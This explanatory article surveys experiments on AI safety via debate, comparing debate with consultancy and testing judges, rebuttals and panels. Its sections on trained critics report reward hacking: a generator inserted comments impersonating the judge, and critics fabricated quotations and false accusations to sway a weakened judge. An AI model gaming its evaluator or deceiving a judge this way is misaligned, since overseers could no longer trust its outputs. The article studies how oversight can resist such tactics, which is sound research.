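In 46% of the mistakes, the debater defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. This suggests that even experienced debaters often overlook their best points. A judge who treats every omission as a concession would sometimes penalize a debater for an oversight, particularly when the debater has a long story to search.

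The scoring for debaters wasn't zero-sum. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer, so a debater lost 1 point if that probability fell from 50% to 25% but gained only 0.58 if it rose from 50% to 75%. A reply equally likely to have either effect would lower the debater's score by about 0.2 points on average. This gave debaters some reason to avoid risky replies, whereas a score proportional to the judge's probability would not have.

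Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when they replaced the human debaters with GPT-4. The model may not have been good enough at arguing, or at deceiving the judge when it was the adviser.

The 2024 self-play experiment trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates on the same kind of question. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts. Each debater gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech in which it could reply. Each speech earned a reward equal to the judge's expected final confidence in that debater's answer. The trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before training, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

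The researchers also compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, which helps separate the value of replies from the value of hearing both sides.

| Format | What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, with no replies | 75% |
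| Debate | Both sides' speeches together, with replies | 77% |

Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but 7 of those points remained when the two sides didn't answer each other. The other 2 may come from differences in training rather than from replies, because the consultants had learned to persuade a judge with no opponent present, while the debaters had trained against each other. In a separate test, judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, where neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates.

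The debaters at least appeared to engage with each other's arguments. In one debate about why a family was travelling through space, one side quoted a character's hopes of building a community and having many children, and the other quoted the grandfather boasting about his fortune. In the second round, each said the other had misread its quotation. Since the judge couldn't read the story, it had little basis for deciding who was right.

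According to the researchers, either the models failed to refute each other meaningfully, or the judge gained nothing from their refutations. The first explanation suggests a need for better debaters and the second for a better judge, but this experiment doesn't show which is correct. Training also led the debaters to include 96% more quoted words in their speeches. When the judge can't see the text, a new quotation gives it new information, so a debater may well do better to find one than to argue about the previous one.

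### Removing the second round

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates in which the judge could see all the relevant information. One model, the proposer, offered a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended it. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

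The proposer and the critic could both win or both lose, so this wasn't a strictly zero-sum debate. A critic who thought the solution was right could say so and still win. The models also worked from prompts and received no training during the experiment, so they couldn't learn that avoiding an opponent's strongest arguments helps them win.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with a consultancy in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions were correct, a judge that approved everything would be 70% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The table gives the gain from debate and how often the judge checked claims itself when its verdict was right.

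| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checks claims, no critic | Judge checks claims, critic's opening only | Judge checks claims, full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
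| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 25% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, although the gain for the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no significant difference to the other two. Where it helped, it mostly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues then removed the second round, leaving the judge with only the solution and the critic's opening. For the three pairs that debate had helped, the judge gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time, and its overall performance was statistically indistinguishable from its performance with both rounds. Some of the 1–6% of verdicts that changed may have changed by chance, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same material.

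Engaging with the opponent did help, since the critic's opening was a response to the proposer's solution and produced the whole gain. The next step, in which the proposer answered the criticism and the critic followed up, added nothing. For a proposer, the result is closer to the view that some arguments aren't worth answering, because once the judge had checked a specific objection, further advocacy rarely changed the judge's decision.

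The explanation fits how these judges behaved. If a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, a capable judge can work through that input and see whether it does, whatever the proposer says. The proposer's reply matters more when the judge can't check the objection, as in the stories with hidden text.

The last two pairs show that a weak judge doesn't automatically benefit from more rounds. Their critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they had little expertise to offer the judge. The judges also tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking it. The second round seemed to make them check more often, from 16% to 31% in one pair and from 25% to 53% in the other, but this didn't improve their verdicts. These percentages come from small samples of about 20 transcripts for each kind of verdict.

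The explanation remains a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs of models. Elasky and colleagues studied tasks where a program can confirm the answer, and they don't claim the same pattern holds for work that is harder to check, such as research proposals.

### What trained critics learn to attack

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment seldom invented objections. Most of their errors came from endorsing bad solutions. Kenton and colleagues found in a 2026 experiment on competition maths that training for a zero-sum reward can produce a very different critic. In their setup, each of the judge's verdicts went to either the generator or the critic.

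Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both roles. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. They wanted to know whether a critic would prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving at the task.

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic.

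Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions. Its main attacks became pointing out steps that the generator had skipped or failed to justify, which persuaded the judge, and objecting to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real.

Both can be ways of avoiding the opponent's best point. The judge was supposed to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was complete. The criticism that a step was skipped was true and relevant to the solution's quality, but it didn't show that the answer was wrong.

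The critic was rewarded for each verdict it won, so complaints about wording could be worthwhile even though they rarely won a majority of the eight. Suppose an objection has an independent 25% chance of swaying each verdict. It would bring the critic a quarter of the maximum reward on average. If the critic were rewarded only for winning more than half of the verdicts, the same objection would succeed only about 3% of the time. A critic with a weak objection would then have more reason to look for a better one, or to take a chance on attacking the main argument.

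Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic became much less honest, and it easily swayed the judge. It routinely fabricated quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, often with bold text and capital letters.

Adding a third turn, in which the generator could answer the critic, partly made up for this weakness. The judge stayed reliable longest with the extra turn, and longer with the criticism alone than with no critic. The generator's accuracy rose accordingly, almost to the level it had reached under the stronger judge without a rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, the extra turn made no difference.

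That is the best evidence from these experiments that answering an opponent can matter, but the rebuttal also gave the last word to the generator instead of the critic, and gave the judge another contribution from a more capable model. Kenton and colleagues didn't test a debate in which the generator used its last turn to say something new, so the benefit may not have come entirely from answering the criticism.

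Besides making mathematical arguments, the generator sometimes wrote in capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematical details when it had both sides' arguments. A rebuttal may therefore help partly by prompting the judge to re-examine the solution, whether or not the rebuttal itself is carefully argued.

### Why rebuttals can matter in training but not in a test

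The two 2026 results are compatible, mainly because the studies measured different things. Elasky and colleagues asked whether another round of debate changed the verdict when models had no further training, while Kenton and colleagues asked what happened when models were trained over many rounds to win. Elasky and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusion to the first question.

The same rebuttal can be almost useless in one setting and valuable in the other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a fabricated objection fools a weak judge 50% of the time if nobody can answer it and 20% of the time if the generator can, and that rebuttals make no difference to honest objections.

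| How often the critic fabricates an objection | Verdicts that change if nobody can reply |
| --- | --- |
| 5% of debates, before training | 1.5% |
| 80% of debates, after training | 24% |

With an untrained critic, debates with and without rebuttals agreed on 98.5% of verdicts, so a researcher might reasonably leave the rebuttals out. But if someone then trained the critic in the shorter format, it could learn to fabricate objections, and omitting the rebuttals would become harmful.

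Kenton and colleagues observed similar behaviour from the critic whether or not the generator could reply, so the prospect of a rebuttal doesn't seem to have discouraged bluffing. The rebuttal seems to have limited the damage from bluffs without making them rare.

The judges also differed in their ability to check claims. Elasky and colleagues' successful judges checked claims in almost every case, much like the stronger judge in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, and none of these judges gained from another round. The weakened judge was less able to check claims itself, so it needed more help identifying false quotations.

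This explanation has to account for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, which were also poor at checking the critic but gained nothing from rebuttals. Most likely, their debaters had less to teach them. Kenton and colleagues weakened only the judge, so the debaters could still reason at length before speaking. A rebuttal seems to help only when the debater knows something the judge doesn't and the judge is willing to use it.

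### Debaters who may not concede

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required debaters to defend a false answer to the end, which neither of the previous two experiments did. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of factual questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. The prompts told debaters to point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning and to counter criticisms of their own reasoning. Debaters therefore had to engage with each other, but they could choose which criticisms to counter in a speech of at most 100 words.

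Judges gave an answer before and after the debate. Roughly equal numbers of human judges began with true and false beliefs about the general topic. The AI judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Significant change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
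| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Human judges who heard from a single adviser didn't improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. People seem to gain something from hearing opposing debaters who can't concede. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from the debaters' replies, because it had no version in which judges read only the opening speeches. As in the self-play experiment, much of the benefit may have come simply from hearing the other side.

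Debate had less room to improve the AI judges' accuracy, since most of them already answered correctly without it. Gemma-3-4B was less accurate after three rounds of argument than after none, and its accuracy fell close to chance. A debater assigned the false statement did well with this judge despite having no true rebuttal to offer.

Judges' prior beliefs also limited the effect of replies. In another version, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic, but to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. Reading both sides, including the replies, moved Claude Sonnet 4 slightly further towards its starting belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief, by contrast, rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. However,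 the judges were told both to hold a belief and to be willing to change it, so a judge that kept its belief may just have been following the first instruction.

Some versions used panels of judges, where a judge who noticed that a debater had avoided an argument could alert the others. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answers 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%. If only one judge notices that an argument went unanswered, that judge may be more likely to give in than to persuade the others.

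Voting after the debate avoided this pressure, and groups of human judges who voted, with more weight for confident judges, went from 45.8% to 65.3% accuracy. Voting didn't significantly improve the accuracy of AI panels, and expanding the panels from three judges to seven didn't help either. Copies of the same model probably tend to miss the same things, so adding more of them does little to raise a debater's risk of being caught leaving something out.

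### Targeted replies between cooperating models

Replies can have a larger effect when nobody loses by accepting them. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied a cooperative form of debate, with no judge or prize for winning, in which four copies of a model solve the same problem, read one another's answers and revise their own over five rounds.

In the usual version, every model sees all the answers but doesn't have to respond to any particular one. Bao and colleagues added a step in which each model wrote separate advice to each of the others before any model revised its answer. The advice could support, rebut or refine the other model's reasoning, or ask a question, and the recipient could ignore it. With four models, this meant 12 pieces of advice in every round of revision.

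The table gives the average accuracy of the individual models on competition maths (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Format | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared answers only | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| Shared answers and a general instruction to evaluate them critically | 30.4% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
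| Extra criticism of the model's own answer | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| Targeted advice from the other models | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

Targeted advice, which gave the model a particular argument to answer, improved accuracy by an average of 3.6 points, while a general instruction to engage critically added only about 0.6. The third format used as many extra calls to the model as targeted advice did, so the improvement probably didn't come only from more computation.

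Bao and colleagues also had another AI model rate each reply for "Rebuttal Precision", or how well it engaged with a specific argument and its error. Targeted advice raised these ratings on all three sets of questions. The ratings are the closest thing to a direct measure of engagement in these experiments, but they don't show whether debaters answered the strongest argument, because a reply can score well by precisely rebutting a minor point.

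The advice also made the models more selective about changing their minds. On the maths problems without advice, a model with a wrong answer was 0.85 times as likely to correct it as a model with a right answer was to abandon it. With targeted advice, this ratio rose to 1.96.

The cooperating models gained when a good objection persuaded them to revise. A zero-sum debater can't benefit from a reply in this way, because accepting a decisive objection usually means losing. The results support requiring replies to particular arguments when the aim is to find the right answer, but they don't show that a debater who wants to win should offer such replies voluntarily.

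### Where replies pay and where avoidance is free

In these experiments, replying is most useful when the judge can't easily check a claim but will reconsider it if a better-informed speaker explains what is wrong with it. The weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment is the clearest example. Debaters also had a reason to reply in Michael and colleagues' experiment, because judges could ask about a missing answer and continue the debate until they got one. Debaters lose that reason when the judge is in a hurry to finish.

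Avoiding an opponent's strong argument does a debater little harm when the judge checks the important claims unaided. A proposer facing one of Elasky and colleagues' better judges could have skipped the second round with almost no effect on the verdict. That is a reason not to spend time on a reply, but a proposer whose solution is wrong still can't escape a strong argument by avoiding it, because the judge will usually find the error anyway.

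Judges who neither check claims nor learn from replies also don't penalize debaters for avoiding an opponent's strongest arguments, and debaters may benefit from working on how their speeches sound to such judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that the way debaters presented their arguments could shift human verdicts towards either side, regardless of which was right.

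The order of speeches can leave debaters no chance to answer an argument. In the self-play experiment and in the debates with Claude Opus 4.5, both debaters spoke at the same time in every round, so neither could answer an argument first made in the final round, and the judge couldn't fairly treat silence about it as an admission. Letting each side reply once more, with no new arguments allowed, would give debaters a chance to answer and let the judge count silence against them.
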